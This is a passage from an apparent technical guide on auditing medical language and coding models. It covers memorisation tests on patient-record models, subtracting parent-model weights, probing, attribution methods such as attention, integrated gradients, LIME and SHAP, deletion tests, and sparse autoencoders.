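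An average like this can hide a few people whose records are easy to identify, so auditors also report the share of training records the attack finds at a low false alarm rate. At a 1% false alarm rate, the attack on Llemr found 1.46% of the training pairs. If 1% of the pairs an attacker tested came from the training data, only about 1.5% of the attacker's positive results would be right. An attacker with many questions about the same patient might do better by combining the results.

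*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) found no statistically significant sign of training-set membership in EHRMamba2, another model of coded MIMIC-IV records. The researchers also looked for sensitive diagnoses that the model could not reasonably have inferred from the prompt. In one case, the prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might. In another, the prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts.

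To separate inference from memory, the researchers changed a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and ran the prompt again. A prediction that disappears after a small change suggests that the model has memorised one person, while one that stays similar across nearby ages suggests a general pattern. In the two examples shown, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar.

Memorization is hardest to rule out for patients with rare conditions. Tonekaboni and colleagues prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis that appears only once in the training data, and two of these prompts produced worrying results. One included a code for sedative dependence, and the model predicted substance abuse. The code nearly implies that prediction, so it may not come from memorization. Testing the model on held-out patients with the same code would help settle the question, but there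 may be none for a diagnosis this rare.

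## Finding what medical training changed inside the model

Searching the training data shows what a model could have learned. An auditor who has the weights can also check what medical training changed by comparing the medical model with its parent, the general model its developers started from. Another check, probing, tests what information the model has encoded. With either check, auditors can easily assume, without testing, that the model's answers depend on what they find inside it.

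### Subtracting the parent from the medical model

In *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), researchers at Oracle Health AI and two universities compared two medical models with their parent models. They compared MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 4B, and the medical reasoning model HuatuoGPT-o1 7B with Qwen2.5 7B.

A model stores most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. Subtraction makes sense only if every matrix in the medical model has a counterpart in the parent with the same shape and role. The team found 319 such pairs in MedGemma and Gemma. They set aside 81 that process images, because their tests used only text, and kept 238 matrices with 3.2 billion weights. They then added the difference back to the parent in fractions:

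W(t) = W(parent) + t × [W(medical) − W(parent)]

If a weight is 0.20 in the parent and 0.26 in the medical model, it is 0.23 in the blend at t = 0.5. The team tested these blends on 1,810 multiple-choice questions, mostly from MedQA. Gemma got 49.8% right and MedGemma 58.2%.

Retention is the share of this gain that a blend keeps:

retention = (blend's score − parent's score) / (medical model's score − parent's score)

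If the parent scores 0.50, the medical model 0.60 and the blend 0.58, retention is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8.

| Fraction of the difference added (t) | Retention, Gemma to MedGemma | Retention, Qwen2.5 to HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.255 | Not tested |
| 0.25 | 0.458 | Not tested |
| 0.50 | 0.863 | 0.866 |
| 0.60 | 0.869 | 1.061 |
| 0.80 | 0.941 | 1.085 |
| 1.00 | 0.974 | 1.183 |

Most of the gain returns by the halfway point in both pairs. At t = 1 the text matrices are identical to MedGemma's, so the value of 0.974 is not very surprising. It mainly confirms that the parts the team left out, such as the embeddings (the numbers each token starts with) and the output layer, contribute little to MedGemma's gain.

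Retention can exceed 1 because the formula has no upper limit. The rebuilt HuatuoGPT-o1 keeps its parent's embeddings and output layer, so it isn't an exact copy and can score slightly higher than the original. The gain in this pair was also small. HuatuoGPT-o1 answered 82 more questions correctly than Qwen2.5, and the rebuilt model answered 97 more, so the excess over 1 comes from only 15 questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.962 to 1.547, so the rebuilt model may be no better than the original.

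### Changes outside medicine

The team also gave the models 7,325 questions from outside clinical medicine. MedGemma scored 0.9 points higher than Gemma overall (95% interval −0.2 to +2.0), but it did better on some question sets and worse on others. It gained 9.2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 7.6 on philosophy. It lost 3.2 points on common-sense questions and 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Some sets are small. The six-point fall on Hungarian exam questions, for example, is six questions out of 100.

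The researchers then took the sets on which MedGemma had lost at least two points and measured how much of the loss each blend reversed. The halfway blend reversed 74% of it while keeping 86% of the medical gain. The 74% is probably too high. The researchers chose these sets because MedGemma's scores had dropped on them, so some of the drops were likely due to chance, and almost any other version of the model would appear to reverse those.

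By the same measure, the rebuilt MedGemma had nearly all of the original's losses at t = 1, as it should. In the second pair, the rebuilt HuatuoGPT-o1 had fewer than half of its original's losses, so the parts left out of the rebuild probably matter more in that model.

### Why no single component holds the medical skill

Each layer contains attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) matrices, which process each token separately. Earlier research often linked the storage of facts to the MLP matrices, so they are a natural place to look for the effects of medical training.

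If these matrices held the medical skill, adding their changes alone to the parent model should reproduce the whole gain, and adding the changes from a random selection of matrices of the same total size should reproduce less of it. Removing the attention changes from the medical model, called a rollback, should not reduce the gain. The team ran all three tests, repeating the random selection ten times.

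| Changes included, at full strength | Retention, MedGemma | Retention, HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP changes only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random matrices with as many weights as the MLP | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random matrices with as much total change as the MLP | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| All changes except attention (rollback) | 0.699 | 0.756 |
| All changes except MLP (rollback) | 0.359 | 0.293 |

In MedGemma, the MLP changes restored only 70% of the gain, and random selections of the same number of weights restored more on average. In HuatuoGPT-o1, the MLP changes restored the full gain, but so did both kinds of random selection. The result therefore seems to depend mostly on how much of the update the auditor includes. Removing the MLP changes also left about a third of the gain, so the MLP can't hold all of it.

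The MLP holds 83% of the weights under study in MedGemma, so any random selection of that size must include at least 80% of the MLP's weights. The random controls therefore show that replacing some MLP changes with attention changes does no harm, but not that the MLP is unimportant. When the team matched the amount of change instead of the number of weights, MedGemma's MLP did somewhat better than the random selections (0.699 against 0.563), so it may still contribute more than its share.

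The rollback figures for HuatuoGPT-o1 need rechecking. Removing the attention changes should produce the same model as applying only the MLP changes. Both tests give 0.699 for MedGemma, but they give 1.024 and 0.756 for HuatuoGPT-o1, possibly because the rollbacks started from the released model, with its own embeddings and output layer.

Rolling back the MLP changes undid 59% of MedGemma's selected losses outside medicine but also removed 64% of the medical gain.

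Examining smaller parts of the models gave no simpler answer. When the team left out any one of HuatuoGPT-o1's seven kinds of attention and MLP matrix, retention was still 1.085 or more. They also ranked MedGemma's individual MLP units by how strongly each contributed to its layer's output. The top 100 units for medical questions were largely the same as the top 100 for the non-medical questions on which MedGemma had got worse.

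Other methods locate medical knowledge in different parts of the model. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that editing medical facts in Llama models worked best in layers 4 to 8, whereas earlier work on general facts had pointed to the middle layers. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) places most medical processing in Llama 3.3 70B in the first half of the layers. When a study claims that medical knowledge is stored in one part of a model, an auditor should check whether it tested an equally large part elsewhere in the model as a control.

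### Choosing a parent and a test

The method doesn't work for PubMedBERT or GatorTron because their developers trained them from scratch, so there is no parent model to compare them with. It would work for BioBERT, which kept BERT's vocabulary, so even the two models' embeddings can be compared directly.

A developer may also have released two possible parents, a raw pretrained model and a version trained to follow instructions. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied the weight differences between three medical models and their parents. Subtracting the difference lowered average accuracy on ten medical tests from 72.4% to 25.3% for a Llama 3 model whose parent was a raw pretrained model, but only from 79.3% to 78.9% for MediPhi, whose parent already followed instructions. The Llama model fell to 9.4% on one test, which suggests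 that it had stopped giving usable answers, even if it still encoded medical knowledge. To isolate medical training, the auditor should therefore choose the instruction-trained parent if the developers started from it, as the Oracle team did.

The audit covers only two small models and only multiple-choice questions. The team took whichever answer letter the model scored highest, so HuatuoGPT-o1 never wrote out the reasoning its developers trained it to produce. Contamination may also account for part of the gain. Medical training can also have effects that multiple-choice questions don't measure. In the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), MedGemma 27B scored 46.0% on the MIMIC-based cases in AgentClinic, a set of simulated consultations, while Gemma 3 27B scored 35.2%. The weight changes behind that larger gain may not follow the same pattern.

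### Fill-in questions

The simplest probe gives the model a sentence with a gap to fill, a method researchers also use to test for racial and gender bias. In *Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?*, Sung, Lee and colleagues (2021) built a test called BioLAMA from 49,000 facts in three databases, with prompts such as "Hepatitis has symptoms such as [Y]". The best encoder's first answer was right 7.3% of the time, and one of its first five was right 18.5% of the time. On two of the three databases, always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have been right more often than the encoder's first answer.

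Sung and colleagues hid the disease or drug in the question to find out how much the models' answers depended on it. Given the prompt "The treatment for [MASK] is [Y]", the models still favoured many of the same answers, and the correlation with their usual answers was above 0.6. One model correctly answered "headache" for pituicytoma, a rare brain tumour, but it also answered "headache" or "pain" for tumours elsewhere in the body. An auditor who scored only the pituicytoma question would have credited the model with a fact it may not have encoded.

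A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. BioBERT's first answers were right 1.8% of the time with prompts written by people and 4.7% with prompts tuned on training examples. The tuned prompts may have drawn out more facts, or the tuning may have steered the model toward common answers.

### Classifiers trained on activations

Another kind of probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a note describes an emergency, from the activations of one layer. The auditor runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations, and trains the classifier on them without changing the model. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

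Probes often recover information that doesn't show up in a model's answers. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes on up to 1,000 questions about medical images. Gemma 3 4B averaged 57% when it answered directly, while a probe on its activations averaged 79%. But only the probe had labelled examples. When the researchers fine-tuned two models on the same data, the probes kept their lead on only two of the three tests. A probe on another model scored 82% on one test with the right images and 67% with blank ones, so much of its success came from the questions' wording. Medical training made no consistent difference to probe accuracy. Probes on six of the 14 medical models were less accurate than probes on the models they were trained from.

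A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training a probe to predict a random label assigned to each word. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise which label goes with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
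|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real labels, but the second can memorise almost anything, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about the model. An auditor probing for drug classes could run the same control by assigning each drug name a random class.

### Encoded information that the model may not use

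Even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, roughly as well as in models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word embeddings the models started with. A clinical encoder could likewise carry information about a patient's insurance from pretraining without using it to predict readmission.

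To test whether the model uses a property, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the answers change. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on the model's main task. In the simplest version, the auditor finds the direction d, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, that separates examples with the property from those without it. The auditor then replaces each activation h with h − (h·d)d, which deletes the part of h along d. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the checks that should accompany this method. One is to remove the same amount of random information for comparison, since any damage to the activations might hurt performance.

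Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, applied this to medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe separated these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger group. Deleting the direction lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, so the model's answers seem to depend on that direction. Liu also tried steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, but none of 29 set-ups reliably improved accuracy. The direction overlapped heavily with the one separating right answers from wrong ones in general, so an auditor can't treat it as a separate error signal to switch off.

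The most striking medical example is weaker than it first appears. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 45% of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. But that figure subtracts recall at one cut-off from AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases. A better program for reading the model's answers also raised recall from 45% to 73%.

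The probe may also have been detecting who wrote the case. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only authorship would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. To rule this out, the auditor should train and test the probe on the doctor's cases alone.

The best steering method for correcting the model fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but broke 4 of 65 correct detections, while changing sparse autoencoder features altered none of the results. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in two models that missed almost every collapsed lung on X-rays. The models kept answering "no" even though probes on their last layer detected the condition with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75.

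Models use some of the medical information they encode. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and OpenBioLLM 8B with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes with them. Copying the activations for the name of a drug group had an average maximum effect of 0.76, almost as large as the 0.80 for the last token of the prompt, which directly precedes the answer. This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, but it locates the information only roughly because the researchers had to patch about ten layers at once.

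A hospital might still use a probe to flag likely errors, since the probe only has to predict them, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads. In that case, the auditor should test the probe on the hospital's own questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes for wrong medical answers lost only about 0.03 in AUROC when the specialty changed and 0.10 when the style of writing changed, but became less reliable, to varying degrees, on other datasets.

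## Explaining one prediction by the words it rests on

A probe tests what a model encodes across many examples. A hospital that questions a single prediction needs to know which words in the patient's note led to it. Attribution methods estimate this by giving each word a score.

*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman with asthma, heart disease and diabetes. She arrived from another hospital in septic shock, and her discharge note records "MSSA endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining by a common bacterium. All four bottles of her blood grew bacteria, and her urine contained E. coli. From this note, a model predicts code 421.0, acute and subacute bacterial endocarditis, from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for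 billing and statistics. Suppose the model gives the code a probability of 0.80 (this and the other probabilities for her note are invented).

### Four ways to score the words

**Attention.** The coding model combines its tokens' activations into one summary for each code. An attention weight is a token's share of that summary. For code 421.0, the weight of token i is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_k),

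where s_i measures how well the token's activations match a list of numbers the model has learned for the code. The weights add up to 1. They apply to the last layer's activations, though, which already include information from other tokens. A large weight on the full stop after "endocarditis" may therefore reflect information about the diagnosis that the model has stored there.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient measures how much the prediction would change if an input number changed slightly. It can be close to zero for an important word if the note has so much evidence of endocarditis that the probability has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) avoids this by starting from a baseline b, such as a note whose tokens are all zeros, and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the real input x:

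score_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂x_i dt

The scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. If the blank note gets a probability of 0.02, the scores add up to 0.78, for example 0.41 for "endocarditis", 0.14 for "MSSA" and 0.23 for everything else. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input with a near-zero prediction. An auditor should check that the blank note's prediction is near zero for each code, because a model may assign a substantial probability to a very common diagnosis when the note is blank.

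Each token has hundreds of input numbers, each with its own score. Edin and colleagues reduced these scores to one number per token, the length of the vector they form. These lengths no longer add up to the change in probability. Because a length is never negative, it also doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the probability.

**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model around one prediction. A program makes many copies of the note with random words blanked out, records the probability of 421.0 for each copy, and fits a linear regression:

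p ≈ w_0 + Σ w_i z_i

Here z_i is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is blank, and copies closer to the original count for more. The weight w_i is the word's score. Because the copies are random, a second run can rank the words differently, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. An auditor should run LIME several times and report only the words that stay near the top.

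**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their scores on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. A word's score is the average change in the prediction when it joins a set S of other words:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Suppose the patient's full note mentions endocarditis twice. The probability is 0.80 with both mentions, 0.78 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Deleting one mention at a time lowers the probability by only 0.02, which suggests that each matters little. SHAP gives each mention the average of 0.68 (its effect when added first) and 0.02 (its effect when added second), which is 0.35.

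A note of 1,700 tokens has about 10^512 subsets, so nobody can compute the exact values for a model like this by trying them all. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, using a regression like LIME's. According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), Kernel SHAP also assumes that the features are independent. Words in a discharge note depend on each other, so many of the copies contain combinations that no doctor would write.

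| Method | Starting point for the scores | Cost for one note |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | None | No extra runs of the model |
| Integrated gradients | An uninformative input, such as all zeros | Typically tens of runs, each with a gradient calculation |
| LIME | Copies of the note with words blanked out | About 45 minutes on an A100 GPU in Edin and colleagues' tests |
| Kernel SHAP | The average prediction in theory, usually a blanked note in practice | About the same as LIME |

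### Whether attention is an explanation

Attention weights need no extra computation, which helps explain their popularity. Lyu and colleagues list them as the interpretability technique for a ClinicalBERT model that predicts readmission and for two models of patient records, Med-BERT and BEHRT.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence. Two of their tasks, detecting diabetes and distinguishing chronic from acute anaemia, used MIMIC discharge summaries.

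The first test compared the attention ranking of words with a gradient ranking, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ on the two hospital tasks was between 0.38 and 0.47. At 0.4, the rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On nearly all the datasets, the gradient ranking agreed more closely with the effect of deleting each word than the attention ranking agreed with either.

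They then changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference, and an optimisation procedure often found very different weights that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. If one heat map highlights "endocarditis", another highlights "asthma", and both sets of weights produce a prediction of 0.80, neither map alone can establish why the model predicted the code. Changing the weights did change the prediction for notes that the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in those notes are near-certain signs of diabetes.

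Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each note, bypassing the part of the network that computes them, so it might be that no trained model would produce those heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained an "adversary" network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On the diabetes task, it matched the original's F1 of 0.775 with clearly different weights (a divergence of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69). Trained models with different heat maps therefore do exist, but their heat maps differ less from the original than Jain and Wallace's did.

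They also tested whether attention weights contain useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context.

| Weights given to the simpler network | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia | F1, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
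| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all three tasks. The adversary's diabetes result is less convincing than it looks, because its weights came from a more extreme version whose F1 was only 0.690. On film reviews, that version matched the original's accuracy, but its weights were still much worse guides than the original's.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Learned attention contains information about which words matter, but an attention heat map doesn't prove that the prediction depended on the highlighted words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that their results are a reason for caution for anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why researchers who want faithful scores for input words would use attention when other methods were designed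 to produce them.

### Deletion tests

An auditor can test any highlight by deleting words and running the model again. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark with evidence marked by people, proposed measures for comparing explanations, and two of them have become standard:

- Comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted probability when the auditor removes the cited words.
- Sufficiency is the fall when only the cited words remain.

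Suppose a highlight includes "MSSA endocarditis" and the positive blood cultures. Without these words, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. With only these words, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.08. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means the words are sufficient. The remaining 0.35 suggests that other parts of the note, such as the septic shock, also support the code.

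These results can mislead because a note with missing words is unlike the notes the model was trained on. If deleting words leaves a sentence that ends at "found to have", the probability may fall partly because the text is odd. The problem is probably worse for sufficiency, where the model is given only a dozen words instead of the whole note.

Deleting random words is a control that shows how much the gaps alone lower the probability. When Edin and colleagues masked up to 100 randomly chosen tokens per note, the probability fell by an average of 3%, compared with 82% when they masked the tokens with the highest attention. Gaps alone therefore explain little of the fall in their tests. But scattered gaps may disturb a note less than losing a whole phrase, so a stricter control would remove random phrases of the same length from the same part of the note.

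Deletion can also make an important word look unimportant, because the model may get the diagnosis from a second mention or partly infer the missing word from the words around it. Replacing every "endocarditis" with "pneumonia" leaves no gaps in the text, but the new word is also evidence that can affect the prediction.

Comparing scores between models is also risky. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible deletion scores depend on how a model works internally, so a difference between two models may be unrelated to their explanations. This matters for *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, in which Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) tested three coding models. Removing the words with the most attention generally hurt LAAT, a recurrent model, more than PLM-ICD, which uses a pretrained biomedical encoder. They suggest that pretraining helps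 PLM-ICD use the remaining text. If so, its lower comprehensiveness partly reflects the model's robustness rather than a bad highlight.

Studies also define the two scores differently. Li and colleagues measured the fall in precision among the top five or eight predicted codes. Edin and colleagues divided the fall in probability by the original probability, then averaged the result over highlights of different lengths. The division alone would turn the 0.45 and 0.08 above into 0.56 and 0.10.

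### How the methods compare on real notes

Edin and colleagues trained the same coding model ten times with different random seeds. They compared its explanations with evidence that professional coders had marked in 61 MIMIC discharge notes.

| Method | F1 against coders' evidence (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Attention | 36.6 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
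| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Input × gradient uses only the gradient at the note itself, and it did about as well here as integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation. Edin and colleagues developed AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by the input × gradient score, after noticing that the two methods often ranked different tokens as most important but rarely made the same mistakes. On a larger set of 242 notes, AttInGrad again matched the coders most closely.

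LIME and Kernel SHAP were so slow that the team tested them on only one of the ten models. LIME's F1 was 36.1, close to attention's 38.3 on that model, while Kernel SHAP's was 21.5. Kernel SHAP's low F1 may be partly due to the cut-off for highlighting a word, because Kernel SHAP had the highest area under the precision–recall curve of any method, and that measure doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

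Attention's agreement with the coders varied much more between seeds than input × gradient's did (a standard deviation of 5.3 points versus 1.2), even though the ten models were almost equally good at coding. Much of the variation seems to come from punctuation and similar tokens, which make up 32% of the notes but only 6% of the coders' evidence. In some models, these tokens received a large share of the highest weights, and those models' attention highlights did worse on both F1 and comprehensiveness. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 by 3.7 points. This makes the highlights look better, but if the model does store information at a full stop, it also hides part of how the model works.

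Training a model on the coders' evidence creates a similar problem. Edin and colleagues trained another version to match its attention to the words the coders had marked, and attention's F1 rose from 36.6 to 42.2, while integrated gradients' F1 hardly changed (31.9 to 32.2). Both should have improved if the model had started to rely on better evidence, so the team suspects that the training mainly corrected the attention weights. Attention's sufficiency score got worse, rising from 0.29 to 0.42, though it varied a lot between seeds.

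### Agreement with clinicians' evidence

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) uses AttInGrad to examine two of these models more closely. The better one highlighted at least one of the coders' tokens in roughly 80% of 586 cases. Exact matches were much rarer, and both models achieved one in only 49 cases. Two of the researchers read the highlights that shared no token with the coders' evidence and judged about half to have the same meaning as that evidence, often because the model had highlighted another mention of the same condition.

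The coders' evidence isn't a perfect standard either. One team marked just enough to justify each code, while another marked all the evidence it found. The two teams had 331 codes in common in the notes they both read, but the first team's evidence was a strict subset of the second's for only 55 of them.

These comparisons also leave out the model's wrong codes, the predictions an auditor most needs to explain, because coders mark evidence only for codes they consider correct. Beckh and colleagues found that the models were more likely to miss a code when the highlight for it contained few words, so a short highlight may be a warning sign.

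Li and colleagues had medical professionals mark evidence in 150 newer MIMIC notes and found much lower agreement. The attention highlights of their three coding models had F1 scores between 3.1% and 5.0%, counting exact token matches. However, they highlighted the 200 tokens with the most attention, and the marked evidence averages about 13 tokens per code. If each code gets its own 200 tokens, even a highlight that included all the evidence would have an F1 of about 12%. PLM-ICD reached 9.5% with 50 tokens and only the 50 most common codes.

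A general model, Gemini 2 Flash, did far better, with an F1 of 30.1%. But Li and colleagues gave Gemini the code and asked it to find supporting text. It would have highlighted the same text whatever the coding model had relied on, so the result is evidence of plausibility only.

### What a highlight leaves out

A highlight doesn't show how the model handled negation. The highlight on "endocarditis" could look the same whether the note reports endocarditis or says "no evidence of endocarditis". LIME and SHAP can give "no" a negative score, but methods that report only the size of an effect discard the sign. The auditor can test the model by adding "no evidence of" before "endocarditis" and checking that the probability falls.

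A highlight also doesn't show how findings combine. Suppose a different version of the note never names endocarditis but reports bacteria in the blood and a growth on a heart valve. The model predicts the code only when both findings are present. SHAP gives these findings the same scores as it gave the two repeated mentions in the earlier example.

| Words left in the note | Two mentions, either is enough | Two findings, both needed |
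|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One of the two | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SHAP score for each | 0.35 | 0.35 |

To separate the two cases, the auditor has to delete the phrases one at a time and then together.

A highlight doesn't explain why a word mattered. Beckh and colleagues found that the highlighted words included the drug acyclovir as well as "shingles", and "anxiety" as well as "depression" for a depressive disorder. A drug may be a reasonable clue to a diagnosis, but doctors can prescribe it for other conditions. Some highlights are hard to interpret, such as "pirin", a fragment of "aspirin". *Beyond Label Attention* (2024) uses internal features to find meanings for most of the medically irrelevant tokens that attention highlights.

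If the words highlighted for endocarditis included an antibiotic, the model might have learned that doctors use it for heart infections, or only that one hospital's endocarditis notes tend to mention it. An auditor could replace the drug with another standard treatment for the same infection. A large fall in the probability of 421.0 would suggest that the model depends on that particular drug name, and the auditor would then check whether the same thing happens in other patients' notes.

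## Translating internal activations into named medical concepts

Models sometimes give high attention weights to words with no medical meaning. In *Beyond Label Attention*, a medical coding model did this with "and" when it predicted code 998.59, postoperative wound infection. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. One feature active at "and" corresponded to wounds that fail to heal, so the activations there probably included information from the surrounding words. An auditor who can list the named features, or concepts, behind a risk score can look for ones unrelated to the patient.

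### How a sparse autoencoder works

The developer picks one layer of the model, runs a large collection of text through it, and records the activations h of every token. The model itself doesn't change. The SAE's encoder turns h into a much longer list of feature values:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

W, b and c are weights that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from the features:

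ĥ = b + Σ z_j d_j

Each d_j is a direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and together the directions form the dictionary. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose a token had only two activations, 1.3 and 0.4, and the dictionary contained the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild them exactly as 1.3 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1), or as 1.0 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.17 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so training favours the second. Nothing in the loss refers to medicine, so people have to check afterwards whether the chosen features match anything a doctor would recognise.

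Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values for each token and sets the rest to zero.

An SAE describes one layer, so an auditor who wants to follow a concept through the model has to train several. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one SAE on a large language model takes 500 to 3,000 GPU-hours, or very roughly $1,000 to $4,000 for a typical run. They describe SAEs as tools for auditing a model after training and say that SAEs can't establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

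### The first results in medical coding

*Beyond Label Attention* (2024) was an early test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on clinical text. The researchers trained SAEs on the last layer of a medical coding model, using 38,427 MIMIC-III notes. To link features to codes, they subtracted one feature at a time and recorded which codes' probabilities changed most. They then took the stop words, such as "and", that had high attention weights for some code, and checked whether that code was among the ten most closely linked to the word's active features. This was true for 91% of the stop words with SAE features, 61% with the model's own activations as features, and 37% with a random encoder.

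A feature can pass this test of links to codes without having a meaning that anyone could name. A physician and a medical scientist in training tested the meanings separately. For each feature, they saw the four tokens that activated it most, mixed with one unrelated token, and had to pick out the unrelated one. They succeeded for 49% of features from one SAE and 56% from another, compared with 41% to 45% for simpler methods and 20% expected by chance. With about 100 features per method, most of the differences between methods could be luck.

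Subtracting features was also barely more precise than removing whole words. Subtracting the features of highlighted tokens lowered the top code's probability by 0.326 times the combined change in all the other codes. Removing the tokens themselves gave a ratio of 0.316.

### Naming a feature and testing the name

The usual way to name a feature is to give a language model some passages on which the feature is active, often with others on which it isn't, and ask for a short description. A second model, or a person, then gets the description and tries to predict where the feature is active in new text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, describe three versions of this test:

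- Detection asks whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- Fuzzing asks whether it is active on one highlighted word.
- Simulation asks how strongly it is active on each token.

When a feature's description fails a test, the feature may have no clear meaning, or the description may just be bad. Paulo and Belrose therefore proposed an intruder test that needs no description. A judge sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. The researchers acted as judges for 56 features of a small general-purpose model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Their accuracy was 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. About one feature in seven scored below 30%.

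Most names are based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly. In a medical audit, the same feature may also be weakly active in thousands of other notes, and a name chosen from the top ten passages may not fit them.

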